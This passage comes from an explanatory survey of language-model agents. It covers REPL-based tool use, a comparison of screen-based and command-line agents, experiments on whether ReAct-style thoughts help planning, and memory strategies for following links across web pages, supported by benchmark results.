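         for q in context.splitlines()]
kinds.count("place")
```

and this one action makes thousands of separate calls, each with a tiny context of its own. Python does the counting.

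Zhang and colleagues tested this on several kinds of long input. Questions in BrowseComp-Plus require facts from several documents among a thousand. In OOLONG, the agent must classify almost every line of its input and then add up the results, much like the example above. Questions in OOLONG-Pairs are about pairs of lines, so the work grows with the square of the input's length. All the scores below are for GPT-5, which has a context window of 272,000 tokens. The cheaper GPT-5-mini handled the calls made from inside the REPL.

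| System | BrowseComp-Plus (6 to 11 million tokens) | OOLONG (131,000 tokens) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the input in its context | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| REPL, no calls to a model | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| REPL with calls to a model | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| OpenCode, with the input in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, nearly all of the gain comes from keeping the input out of the context. The input is too long for GPT-5 to read directly, and storing it in a variable works about as well as storing it in a file that OpenCode, an ordinary programming agent, can search. OOLONG would fit in the context window. There, the REPL alone did worse than reading the text directly, and only the calls to a model brought an improvement. The calls also helped on OOLONG-Pairs, where OpenCode did very poorly. OOLONG has only 50 questions and OOLONG-Pairs only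 20, so the difference between 56.0 and 52.0 is weak evidence, but the difference between 58.0 and 4.8 is too large to dismiss.

### Working a website from inside the interpreter

A REPL can also control a browser, if the harness provides a function for clicking and typing. *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system, REPL-Plan. The model writes Python line by line and calls `act` to take an action in the environment, so a single `for` loop can open every product in a list of search results.

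REPL-Plan's most original feature is that the model can call a function that does not exist, such as `matches_description("has cherry switches")`. Python would normally stop with an error, but REPL-Plan opens a new REPL for that function, where the model works on the smaller problem until it calls `answer` to return a value. Nobody has to write a rule for whether a keyboard matches a description, because the model reads the page and decides. The main REPL receives only the answer, not the pages the model read to reach it.

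Liu and colleagues tested REPL-Plan on live shopping sites, where a page could take up 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. They compared it with ReAct, the method from the first section that alternates thoughts and single actions. Both used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. On simple tasks, such as putting any laptop in the basket, both reached 86.7% of an expert's score. On tasks such as adding every printer that prints at least 12 pages a minute, REPL-Plan reached 39.6% and ReAct 17.6%.

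A read-eval-print loop can let a model rely on Python to keep its place in a list. In a search for keyboards on Dell's site, the ReAct agent lost its place and opened the same Alienware keyboard again and again. In REPL-Plan, the model made up a link number and clicked on the wrong thing, but the Python loop then moved on to the next product.

REPL-Plan's results also depended on the ability to open new REPLs and on the exemplars. Liu and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks in WebShop, the simulated shop. When the model could not open new REPLs, the success rate with GPT-3.5 fell from 52% to 24%, because all the code and pages accumulated in one history. Small bugs in the exemplars had little effect. Success stayed at 52% with GPT-3.5 and fell from 44% to 40%, or one task, with GPT-4o-mini. Removing the exemplar for one important function, so that the model had to write its own version, lowered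 success to 28% with GPT-3.5 and 16% with GPT-4o-mini. REPL-Plan was therefore good at repairing code but relied heavily on examples of how to divide up the work. It also had no advantage on short WebShop tasks, where it scored 47% and a mainly text-based method scored 49%.

### An agent that writes its own tools

REPL-Plan's programmers wrote its functions for clicking. In *From Language Models to Practical Self-Improving Computer Agents*, Sheng (2024) started GPT-4 with only the command line of a Windows computer. His harness saves the model's Python code to a fixed file, runs its terminal commands, and returns their output. The prompt explains this and suggests writing reusable programs to "make tools for yourself".

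In the first of three case studies, the user asks for a tool that displays chosen lines of a file. GPT-4 writes the program, copies it to `viewfile.py` and runs it on a sample file containing a poem, then tests it again by displaying only the first two lines. The user next asks for an editing tool and specifies its functions in some detail. In the later case studies, the agent builds a program for retrieving stored text and works with the user to build tools that let the interpreter search and read the web. The agent then uses these tools for web tasks.

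The examples show that a model can build its own tools, but Sheng reports no success rates and admits that the examples may be "cherry-picked". "Self-improving" is also a generous description, since the model's weights stay the same and, in the first case, a person decided which tools to build. But the tools are files on a disk, so a later session can use them without having the original session in its context, as long as its prompt mentions them.

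### When the program answers the wrong question

The library session ended with an average of 225 visitors per Sunday. The arithmetic is right, but the answer is probably not what the user wanted. In the first section's example, Ashby Road Library opened on Sundays only from October to April, which was 30 Sundays in 2025. The file has a zero for each of the other 22. The program divided 11,700 visits by all 52 Sundays, but dividing by the 30 when the library was open gives 390.

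The code ran without an error, so the model received no message to react to. An interpreter reports only the mistakes it can detect, such as a comma in a number, and it can't detect whether "average Sunday" should include days when the building was locked. Gao and colleagues likewise say that their own method guarantees an accurate answer only if the model writes the right program. An agent might have noticed the zeros if the model had decided to print the Sunday counts before averaging them.

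A model with a REPL can also use code where code is a poor fit. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder, a large open model made for programming, resorted to keyword rules to classify text when it didn't have the function for calling a model. They also tried their system on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems that require long reasoning instead of long inputs. With the REPL, GPT-5.2 rose from 36.6% to 93.0% on chess and from 53.6% to 86.7% on logic, but fell from 26.0% to 5.6% on mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% on computer science. When the researchers added hints on how to break the problems down, it scored 32.0% on mathematics and 46.0% on computer science, slightly above its results without a REPL. So GPT-5.2 could use the REPL for these problems, but without hints it seems to have divided them up badly.

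### Code or clicks

By 2026 many agents could operate a whole desktop through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, and researchers began to compare this directly with typing commands. *HybridCUA* (2026) points out that editing text or repeating an operation on many files may take a long series of clicks where a short program would do, and that each extra click is another chance for an error that spoils the remaining steps.

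Agents don't always do better with commands than with the screen. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of agent on the same 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs, with the same starting files and automatic checks. The best agent using the screen, with GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks and took 456 seconds per task. The best agent using commands, with the newer GPT-5.5, completed 48.2% and took 188 seconds per task. When both kinds of agent used GPT-5.4, the one using the screen completed 59.1% and the one using commands completed 24.3%.

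But the agents with commands had to make every change through a ready-made set of commands for each application, rather than programming freely. Those commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks. After the researchers filled the gaps in the command sets, success rose to 69.3%. They treat this as an upper limit because they used the checks to find the gaps. The experiment therefore tests the quality of a command set more than what a model can do with a REPL.

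*OpenComputer* (2026) compares an agent that works through the screen with one that uses command-line tools, a shell and Python. On 343 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 73.0% of the time through the screen and 67.2% with commands and code. The command-line agent was modestly less accurate but more than four times as fast, at 141 seconds per task against 622. The tasks may have slightly favored the screen agent, because their instructions described the steps in terms of the graphical interface. Zhou and colleagues had to rewrite those instructions before using the tasks as the basis for their own benchmark.

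In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), every phone agent with a shell outperformed every one with a touchscreen, and took about half as many steps. The gap was largest, about 52 percentage points, on tasks that required totals or rankings, which a database query can compute in one line. However, the researchers had picked these 45 tasks because they suited commands. The models were not comparable either, since the shell agents included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.3 Codex, while the touchscreen agents used much smaller models with 8 to 32 billion weights.

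Clicking may no longer be much of a handicap. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) had the same Gemini models carry out four kinds of visual task, such as finding a place in a 3D building, either by clicking or through text commands for the same operations. The scores were within four points of each other, and clicking scored higher in two of the four. If that holds for ordinary software, the remaining advantage of code is mostly the loops, variables and exact results seen in the library session, and it should matter most in tasks that need them.

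An agent can also combine clicks and commands within the same task, as Qwen's agent for operating computers does. According to its developers' *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), commands made up 40.7% of its actions on one set of desktop tasks and 55.1% on another set with longer tasks. It is less certain whether a higher share of commands makes an agent more successful. *OSWorld-Science* (2026), which tested recent models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on scientific software, found that runs with a higher share of clicks were slightly less successful. That result was only just significant (p = 0.05, with no correction for the other habits tested), and the reason may be that agents click more when a task is hard.

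## Does writing out thoughts between actions help the model plan?

Natbot prompted GPT-3 for a command at every turn and left it little room to write anything else. In October 2022, the month after natbot appeared, Yao and colleagues published ReAct, which lets the model also write sentences between commands, such as a plan, a comment on the last observation or a guess about where to look next. In a household game, these thoughts raised the success rate of Google's PaLM-540B from 45% to 71%. Researchers at Arizona State University later tried the same game with newer models, and several did better when the thoughts came all at once or were left out than when they came between commands.

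A model that plans writes down steps it has not yet taken, and those steps then influence what it does. But a model could produce similar text by copying the sequence in its prompt's examples and changing the nouns. Planning and copying are hard to tell apart when the new task closely resembles the examples, as it did in the household game.

### How a thought can affect an action

ReAct adds language to the set of possible actions (A ∪ L in the first section's notation), and a thought ℓ changes only the context, from c to (c, ℓ). The probability that the next command is a is then

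p(a | c) = Σ p(ℓ | c) × p(a | c, ℓ),

where the sum runs over all the thoughts the model might write first. If p(a | c, ℓ) is the same whatever ℓ contains, the thoughts are idle. If it varies, a good thought helps and a bad one does harm. An experimenter can therefore test the value of thoughts by changing them and checking whether the commands change too.

Yao and colleagues wrote this trajectory, abridged here, by hand as an example of answering questions using Wikipedia. An orogeny is an episode of mountain building.

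| Kind of text | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | How high is the area that the eastern part of the Colorado orogeny reaches? |
| Thought 1 | Search for the orogeny, find the area, then find its elevation. |
| Action 1 | search[Colorado orogeny] |
| Observation 1 | An episode of mountain building in and around Colorado. |
| Thought 2 | No mention of the eastern sector, so look that up. |
| Action 2 | lookup[eastern sector] |
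| Observation 2 | It extends into the High Plains. |
| Thought 3 | Now find the elevation of the High Plains. |
| Action 3 | search[High Plains] |
| Observation 3 | The name refers to two distinct regions. |
| Thought 4 | Search for the one in the United States. |
| Action 4 | search[High Plains (United States)] |
| Observation 4 | They rise from around 1,800 to 7,000 ft. |
| Thought 5 | That is the answer. |
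| Action 5 | finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft] |

The first thought sets out the whole route. The second and fourth deal with observations that did not contain what the agent needed.

The researchers made three more prompts by deleting parts of their examples. One kept only the actions and observations, one only the reasoning, and one only the question and answer. Any difference in the results should therefore come from the deleted parts.

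### Questions about Wikipedia

HotpotQA is a set of questions that each require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. FEVER is a set of claims, and the model must decide whether Wikipedia supports each one, refutes it or does neither. PaLM-540B received no passages in advance, so it had to rely on its training or on the three commands. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Vote" means the model reasoned in words 21 times without acting and the harness took the most common answer.

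| Prompt | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Reasoning only, with a vote | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| Thoughts and actions (ReAct) | 27.4 | 60.9 |

Adding thoughts to actions raised scores by about two points on each test. But on HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than reasoning without actions, and even worse than answering directly. The search command returned only the opening of an article, or a list of similar titles if the article didn't exist, so a search could easily waste a turn.

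Yao and colleagues labelled by hand 50 right and 50 wrong HotpotQA answers from ReAct, and the same number from a model that reasoned without acting. Among ReAct's wrong answers, 47% involved a reasoning error, which includes getting stuck in repeated steps. Another 23% came after a search that found nothing useful, and 29% were acceptable answers that did not match the answer key exactly. Invented facts caused none of ReAct's wrong answers but 56% of those from reasoning alone. Among the right answers, 14% of those from reasoning alone relied on something invented, compared with 6% for ReAct.

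The repeated steps are also a form of copying. Yao and colleagues suspected that they arose because the harness always took the model's most probable token. Once the same thought and action appear twice in the context, a third copy probably becomes even more likely, and the harness returns the same observation. The model could have broken this cycle by writing a thought that suggested a different action, but in these runs it repeated its earlier thoughts too.

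Since the two methods failed in different ways, the researchers combined them in two ways. In the first, the harness used the vote if ReAct had no answer after seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. This scored 35.1% on HotpotQA and 62.0% on FEVER. In the second, the harness started with the vote and switched to ReAct when no answer got at least half the votes. This scored 34.2% on HotpotQA and 64.6% on FEVER. Systems that other researchers had trained for these tests scored much higher, at 67.5% and 89.5%.

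Smaller models evidently could not learn both when to think and how to act from a few exemplars in a prompt. PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights did worse on HotpotQA with ReAct prompts than with any of the other three kinds of prompt. Yao and colleagues then trained these models on 3,000 ReAct trajectories that ended in the right answer, and did the same for the other methods. After this training, ReAct did best. The 8-billion-weight model trained with ReAct outperformed every prompted version of the 62-billion-weight model, and the 62-billion-weight model trained with ReAct outperformed every prompted version of PaLM-540B.

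### A household and a shop

ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house. The agent gets a task, such as examining a sheet of paper under a desk lamp, and types commands such as `go to coffeetable 1` and `take paper 2`. A house can have more than 50 places to search, and an expert may need more than 50 steps to finish a task. The six types of task are putting an object somewhere, putting two objects somewhere, cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it somewhere, and examining an object under a lamp.

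For each type, Yao and colleagues annotated three solved games with thoughts and put two of the games in each prompt. Varying the pair and its order gave six prompts. They added thoughts only at some steps, to divide the task into sub-goals, note when one was complete, choose the next, or suggest where an object was likely to be. The model decided for itself when to write a thought.

On 134 new games, the best of six prompts with thoughts succeeded 71% of the time, and the best of six without them succeeded 45% of the time. Choosing the best prompt raises both figures. The average with thoughts was 57%, and the researchers reported an average relative gain of 62% from thoughts, which implies an average of around 35% without them. Even the worst prompt with thoughts (48%) did better than the best one without. Without thoughts, the agent often lost track of what it had done. In one game, it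 kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that did not contain one.

These results are good evidence that thoughts helped PaLM keep track of its progress. They are weaker evidence of planning, because the two examples in each prompt always showed the same type of task as the test. The prompt for heating an egg, for instance, included two complete trajectories of heating something, with the sub-goals already worked out. On tasks with two objects, which need the longest sequence of sub-goals, the best result was 41% with or without thoughts.

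WebShop, the simulated shop from the first section, contains 1.18 million products copied from Amazon. A typical instruction asks for a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140. The agent succeeds if the product it buys meets every requirement. Given a single exemplar and tested on 500 instructions, PaLM succeeded 40.0% of the time with thoughts and 30.1% without, while human experts reached 59.6%. The thoughts mostly helped the model match messy product pages to the instruction, for example by noting that a bench came in a suitable size and colour and was ready to buy. This is closer to checking a page against a list than to planning. The experts looked at more products and rephrased their searches more often than the model did.

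Yao and colleagues also tried the prompts on text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. According to *ReAct Prompting*, the page that accompanies their code, GPT-3 did better than PaLM in ALFWorld (78.4% against 70.9%) but worse in WebShop (35.8% against 40%). On samples of 500 questions, it scored a point higher on HotpotQA and eight points lower on FEVER. The format therefore worked with a second model, but all of these runs included thoughts, so they don't measure how much the thoughts contributed.

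### Changing what the thoughts contain

In another ALFWorld experiment, Yao and colleagues limited the thoughts in the prompt's examples to breaking down the current goal and stating the current sub-goal, as in Inner Monologue, an earlier system for robots. The thoughts no longer included when a sub-goal was complete, what the next one was or where household objects usually are. The best success rate fell from 71% to 53%, and the average from 57% to 48%. The content of the thoughts therefore affected PaLM's performance, although part of the drop came from the lack of common sense about where to find things rather than the lack of a plan.

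They also edited the thoughts during a game. In one run, the agent was failing after writing something false in a thought. A person deleted the false sentence and added hints to a later thought, and the agent then completed the task. This is only one example, and the hints gave the agent information it had not worked out for itself, but it does show that changing the thoughts (ℓ in the formula above) changed the agent's commands in that game.

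### The same game with newer models

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, argued that ReAct's thoughts contributed little to its success. They ran ALFWorld with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus and changed only the exemplars. In one variation they moved all the thoughts to the beginning of each exemplar, and in another they replaced every thought with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", a sentence with no information about the task. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, a revised version of the same work, added runs without thoughts and a second version of GPT-4. The table gives the revised version's success rates as percentages.

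| Model | No thoughts | Thoughts between actions | All thoughts at the start | Uninformative thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.0 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | not reported | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 |

The GPT-3.5 models played all 134 games and the others only 60, to save money. (For GPT-3.5-Instruct with thoughts between actions, the 2024 version gives 44.7% instead of 50.7%.)

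Moving the thoughts to the start helped every OpenAI model. It raised GPT-3.5-Turbo from 27.6% to 46.6%, so for these models the benefit cannot come from alternating thoughts with actions. But the moved thoughts still contain a plan. In the exemplar about an apple, the model first writes that it must find the apple, take it and put it on the side table, and lists places to look. Compared with no thoughts, this opening plan added 12 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 18 for GPT-3.5-Instruct and 7 for Claude, but lowered the June version of GPT-4 by 30. The results therefore count against interleaving more than against planning, which appears to have helped three of the four models that have results both with the opening plan and without thoughts.

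Verma and colleagues also concluded that the content of the thoughts has very little influence on performance, but their own results for Claude contradict this. Claude's success rate fell from 56.6% (34 of 60 games) to 30% (18 of 60) when the thoughts were uninformative. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and it left Claude doing worse than it did with no thoughts. The researchers mention the decline but make no exception for Claude in their conclusion. The conclusion fits the GPT models better, since task-related thoughts mostly did no better than the empty sentence.

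Two other variations are less informative than they look. Reversing the order of the sentences within each thought made little difference, which Verma and colleagues took as a sign that the models were ignoring the thoughts. But a model that used the thoughts would find the same information in either order. With two failed commands added to each exemplar, the June version of GPT-4 succeeded 60% of the time. The prompt printed for this variation contains no thoughts, so this result belongs with the 70% in the first column.

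The fall from 70% to 26.7% in that version of GPT-4 is the strongest evidence against writing out thoughts. The thoughts could have caused some of the fall. In a sample run, an agent had to put a pencil on a shelf, and any shelf would do. It found one shelf empty and another with a mug on it, and each time wrote that it needed to find a different shelf. Its later thoughts built on this mistake until the attempt failed.

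The format probably caused much of the trouble, though. OpenAI and Anthropic had trained most of these models to hold conversations, whereas ALFWorld accepts one bare command at a time. GPT-4o scored zero in every variation because it explained its failures in ordinary prose, which the harness could not parse as a command. Claude also scored zero until the researchers added an instruction to give only one action at a time. The same instruction reduced GPT-3.5-Turbo's score to about 1%. Because one instruction could change the scores this much, the table reflects how well each model fitted a prompt from 2022 as much as whether thoughts help it plan.

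### How much depends on the exemplars

When Verma and colleagues used exemplars of a different type of task, every model's success rate fell to between 0% and 6.6%. With one matching exemplar and one from another task, GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate fell to 17.9%, but GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude did about as well as before, so one matching exemplar was enough for those two.

They attribute the collapse to models imitating examples instead of reasoning, but much of it has a simpler explanation. Natbot's prompt listed its five commands, but the ALFWorld prompt listed none, so the model had to learn them from the exemplars. For tasks that involved putting an object somewhere, both exemplars showed how to examine something under a lamp, which never requires putting anything down. ALFWorld also has separate commands for cleaning, heating and cooling, and in each case the substitute exemplars came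 from tasks that do not use that command. In five of the six pairings, the exemplars probably lacked a command that the agent needed, so even an agent that could plan well would have struggled.

Two smaller tests avoid this problem. When the exemplars showed how to put one object somewhere and the task was to do it with two, the success rate of GPT-3.5-Instruct fell from 52% to 9%, although the agent only had to repeat the same sequence of commands. When the exemplars showed heating an object and then putting it somewhere, and the task was only to put an object somewhere, success fell from 18% to 0%. This is the best evidence in the dispute that a model was copying a sequence instead of planning one, although it comes from a single model that is now very old.

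A third test was flawed. The researchers replaced the names of objects and places in the exemplars with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet". GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 27.6% to 1.6%, while GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude lost little. But replacing "pen" with "ballpointpen" seems to have altered other words too, because the printed exemplar contains the command `oballpointpen refrigerator 1` where it should have `open`. Similarly, "potato" became "saucepanato". A model that copied the command exactly could no longer open anything. The result is therefore some evidence about copying, but little evidence about whether models understand synonyms.

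Bhambri and colleagues found success rates of 8% or less in WebShop for every model and every prompt. They suggested that this was because their randomly chosen instructions had less in common with the exemplar. But Yao and colleagues also used one exemplar for 500 varied instructions and reached 40%, and GPT-3.5 succeeded on about half of a small set of WebShop tasks in the REPL-Plan experiments described in the previous section. A mismatch between the models and the harness seems a more likely cause of the low rates. Differences between prompts mean very little when success rates are this low.

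Current agents can often work without exemplars. In Wang and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the agents that wrote Python actions had none, and the best of them solved most of their tasks. The prompt of OpenAI's Codex agent describes the available commands instead of showing solved tasks, and *ReAct Prompting* refers readers to a version in LangChain that works without examples. But *ReAcTree* (2025) defines a ReAct prompt as instructions plus worked examples, and REPL-Plan did much worse when its exemplars no longer showed how to divide up the work. None of these comparisons tests a 2026 model on the same tasks with and without exemplars. They suggest that a list of commands can replace exemplars for teaching the format, but that exemplars may still help to teach a strategy.

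### One plan or many small ones

Writing a plan once at the start should take fewer tokens than writing out thoughts between actions. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, describes an experiment that compared the two approaches on tasks in which an agent calls tools to work with data. One agent made a complete plan and revised it only when necessary, while the other reasoned before every action. They were equally accurate, but the agent with the complete plan used between a third and half as many tokens.

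This fits the results for GPT-3.5 in ALFWorld, where nothing moves unless the agent moves it. Bhambri and colleagues acknowledge that their variation would not work if the environment changed by itself. The survey likewise limits its conclusion to well-defined data tasks. On a website, the agent may not know the next step until a page has loaded, and a plan written beforehand cannot include a button the model has not yet observed.

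Several newer designs keep a plan but let the agent revise it. *Plan-and-Act* (2025) uses one model to write the plan and another to carry it out. To create training examples for the planner, a model works backwards from successful trajectories to the plans that would have produced them. In *SGG-ReflAct* (2026), the agent divides the task into sub-goals and, before each action, compares its situation with the current sub-goal instead of the final one, because early in a long task the final goal is too distant to suggest a next step. This agent did better than both ReAct and Plan-and-Act in nearly all settings, and with a small Llama model the share of invalid actions fell from 43.3% to 29.9%. The system's developers ran this comparison themselves, but the result, like Yao and colleagues' restricted thoughts, suggests that a thought is more useful when it helps to choose the next step.

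The plan may matter more than the other thoughts a model writes. *ReCAP* (2025) presents an agent that repeatedly breaks a task into smaller subtasks. In one test, the agent had to make a cheeseburger with lettuce and tomato, which takes at least 23 rounds. Its success rate stayed about the same when it wrote only its lists of subtasks and its actions, without other thoughts. Limiting how far it could break the task down made it less accurate. This was one task in one simulated kitchen, but it tests planning more directly than most of the ALFWorld variations because it separates the list of future steps from everything else the model writes.

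### Models trained to reason between tool calls

In ReAct, the model wrote its thoughts by imitating a few that researchers had written by hand. Developers now train models to reason before they answer. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats ReAct as the standard loop for prompted tool use, and *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that a reasoning model running in this loop writes out its reasoning at every step before it calls a tool. The loop has not changed since 2022, but the model now learns to write thoughts largely in training and needs no examples in the prompt.

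*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a family of models trained for this pattern, which the developers call interleaved thinking. They contrast it with two alternatives. In the first, the model does all its reasoning before the first action, so it cannot adapt to what it finds. In the second, the model reasons at each turn but the harness deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which saves context space but forces the model to work things out again. MiniMax tested the second alternative and found that keeping the earlier reasoning gave better results, especially in long searches and software engineering. This suggests that the model uses its earlier thoughts as a record of its plan. It could also mean that the model does badly when the earlier reasoning is missing because it was always present in training.

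Reasoning does not help with everything an agent does. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus in simulated physical environments with their reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, the models did better at perception and planning but worse at tasks that need precise movements, such as lining something up. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) tested customer service agents that call tools, and forced them to use a "think" tool before every step. The tool only records text in the agent's context, so it works like a ReAct thought. It did not consistently improve results across models from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The extra thought may have been redundant for GPT-5, which already reasons before it acts, but that does not explain the result for GPT-4o.

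A more revealing test removes reasoning from the training data. *PRIOR* (2026) describes models trained first on demonstrations of tool use and then with reinforcement learning. When the researchers cut intermediate reasoning out of the same demonstrations, the models were less accurate, even with a similar total amount of reasoning before the calls. The total length of the reasoning was also a poor guide to a demonstration's value, because a long trajectory can give little reason for any particular call. The researchers infer that models learn from the reasoning that connects the available evidence to the next call. If so, the content of thoughts matters in training as it did for PaLM and Claude in ALFWorld. But the tests include visual mathematics problems, in which choosing the right tool and interpreting its result matter more than a long plan.

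## How does a model follow links and combine what it reads on many pages?

Answering many questions takes facts from more than one page. An agent has to find one fact, follow a link to the next, and still have the first fact in its context when it writes the answer. Natbot's prompt could not support this because the only history it contained was the last command. Later harnesses keep more of what the model has read, but the model can't reread every page at every step, so there has to be some way to choose what to keep.

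### One question, three pages

In an invented example, a user asks how many years older the architect of Ashby Road Library was than the mayor who opened it. The agent starts on the library's page about its building.

| Turn | Page | Relevant text | Previous command | Model's command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Our building | Designed by Edith Marlow. Opened in 1931 by the mayor, Thomas Reed. Links: "People", "Edith Marlow", "Thomas Reed" | None | `click(People)` |
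| 2 | People | Names of current staff | `click(People)` | `back()` |
| 3 | Our building | Same as turn 1 | `back()` | `click(Edith Marlow)` |
| 4 | Edith Marlow | Architect, born 1884, qualified 1909 | `click(Edith Marlow)` | `back()` |
| 5 | Our building | Same as turn 1 | `back()` | `click(Thomas Reed)` |
| 6 | Thomas Reed | Mayor from 1929 to 1932, born 1891 | `click(Thomas Reed)` | `finish(7 years)` |

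At turn 1 the model has to predict what is on three unseen pages from link labels of one or two words each. "People" is a reasonable place to look for biographies, but that page turns out not to help. Clear labels make prediction easier. *WebWalker* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on several kinds of website and found that they did relatively well on conference sites, probably because the links there are labeled more clearly.

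At turn 4 the model has to pick out 1884 rather than 1909, and then keep track of it while reading two more pages. It should stop at turn 6, when it has both years. If it stopped at turn 4, it would have only one and could make up the other.

### Two moments with the same context

Turns 3 and 5 show the same page after the same command. If the harness gives the model only the question, the current page and the previous command, then c₃ = c₅, so π(a | c₃) = π(a | c₅) for every command a. If the harness also always picks the most probable command, an agent that clicks the Edith Marlow link at turn 3 will click the same link again at turn 5, at turn 7, and so on until it runs out of turns.

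Random sampling can break the cycle, but the agent would still have no record of 1884 when it eventually reached Thomas Reed's page. Neither biography contains both years, so the agent could only guess the answer.

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) reports that most web agents at the time chose each command from the current page alone, and that they often undid their own work or went round in loops. In one task, an agent had to add two kinds of canned fruit from the same brand to a comparison list. It added the first, went back to the home page and never got to the second. A memory makes such loops less likely, but ReAct's agents sometimes repeated themselves even with their whole history in the context.

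### What to keep

We can write the context as cₜ = (q, oₜ, mₜ), where q is the question with its instructions, oₜ is the current page and mₜ is whatever the harness has kept from earlier. After each command the harness updates the memory:

mₜ₊₁ = f(mₜ, oₜ, aₜ).

In natbot, f keeps only aₜ. With a full history, f adds the page and the command to what is already there. The other remedies keep more than natbot but less than a full history.

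| Remedy | What stays in the context | How it could fail in the library example |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | Every page and command so far | The pages fill the window before the agent finds both years |
| Running notes | Facts that the model wrote down, such as "Marlow, born 1884" | The model writes 1909, and the page is no longer there to correct it |
| Summary | A shorter version of the history, written when the window is nearly full | The summary omits 1884 |
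| Pruned pages | The parts of each page that seemed relevant | The harness cuts the paragraph with the link to Thomas Reed |
| Separate calls | A short result from another model call, which read the page by itself | The call reports Marlow's buildings because its prompt did not mention her age |

Keeping the full history is the simplest of these and loses nothing until the context window is full, but web pages can fill it quickly. Ten of the longest shopping pages in the REPL-Plan experiments would take up 200,000 tokens.

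Recursive Language Models keep long pages out of the main context by making separate model calls from inside a REPL. Many search agents use a simpler version, in which a second model condenses each page before the main model reads it. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *BrowserAgent* that this is expensive and turns a page with links and buttons into a short static text that the agent can't explore.

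### Notes on top of a full history

WebWalker is both a test and an agent. The test has 680 questions about the official websites of conferences, organisations, games, and schools and universities. GPT-4o drafted the questions from pages on those sites, and people corrected them. Half of the questions require information from one page, between two and four levels deep in the site, and the other half require information from two pages. The agent can only click on links, so the test covers navigation and reading but not tasks such as filling in forms. Few of the answers can come from training, since OpenAI's o1-preview got only 9.9% right without web access.

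The agent has two roles, an explorer and a critic. The explorer receives the page's text and a list of its links, writes a thought and picks a link, but cannot answer the question. After each click, the critic receives the question and the new page, adds anything useful to a memory, and decides whether the memory contains enough to answer the question. If it doesn't, the explorer continues, for up to 15 clicks. Wu and colleagues compared this agent with an ordinary ReAct agent, giving neither any exemplars. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with GPT-4o. Harder questions are those whose pages are deeper in the site.

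| Questions | ReAct | Explorer and critic |
|---|---|---|
| One page, easy | 53.8 | 55.0 |
| One page, medium | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| One page, hard | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Two pages, easy | 32.5 | 47.5 |
| Two pages, medium | 31.4 | 34.3 |
| Two pages, hard | 15.0 | 15.8 |
| All | 33.8 | 37.5 |

With the critic's notes, the agent answered 25 more of the 680 questions correctly. Twelve of those were easy questions that needed two pages, where one would expect notes to help. The result was not repeated with Qwen-Plus, where both agents answered 35.0% of the easy two-page questions correctly and the overall scores were 33.1% and 33.8%.

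The small gain is less surprising given that both agents already had every earlier page in their context. The experiment therefore tested adding notes to a full history, not replacing the history with notes. Depth mattered far more than the choice of agent, since both agents failed the hardest questions of each kind about equally often.

### Notes instead of earlier pages

BrowserAgent comes closer to testing whether notes can replace earlier pages. At each step the model can write down a conclusion. The next prompt contains the question, the current page, the past commands and the conclusions so far, but none of the earlier pages. Yu and colleagues give the example of a question about the father of the greatest basketball player. If the model decides that the player is Michael Jordan but doesn't write this down, it may lose the connection to the question and search for the greatest player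 again.

The researchers trained this agent, a Qwen model with seven billion weights, on 5,300 trajectories that GPT-4.1 had produced in the same browser, using an offline copy of Wikipedia. They then varied what the context contained and how many steps the agent could take. The scores below are averages over six sets of questions, with up to 1,000 questions from each, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches the answer key exactly.

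| Context | Maximum steps | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All pages so far, with conclusions | 6 | 33.4 |
| Current page, with conclusions | 6 | 34.2 |
| Current page, without conclusions | 30 | 34.8 |
| Current page, with conclusions | 30 | 39.2 |

Dropping the earlier pages did no harm with a limit of six steps. With a limit of 30, writing conclusions raised the score by 4.4 points and helped on all six sets of questions. An agent allowed 30 steps without writing conclusions did hardly better than one allowed six steps with them, so the extra steps were of little use without a record of what the agent had found.

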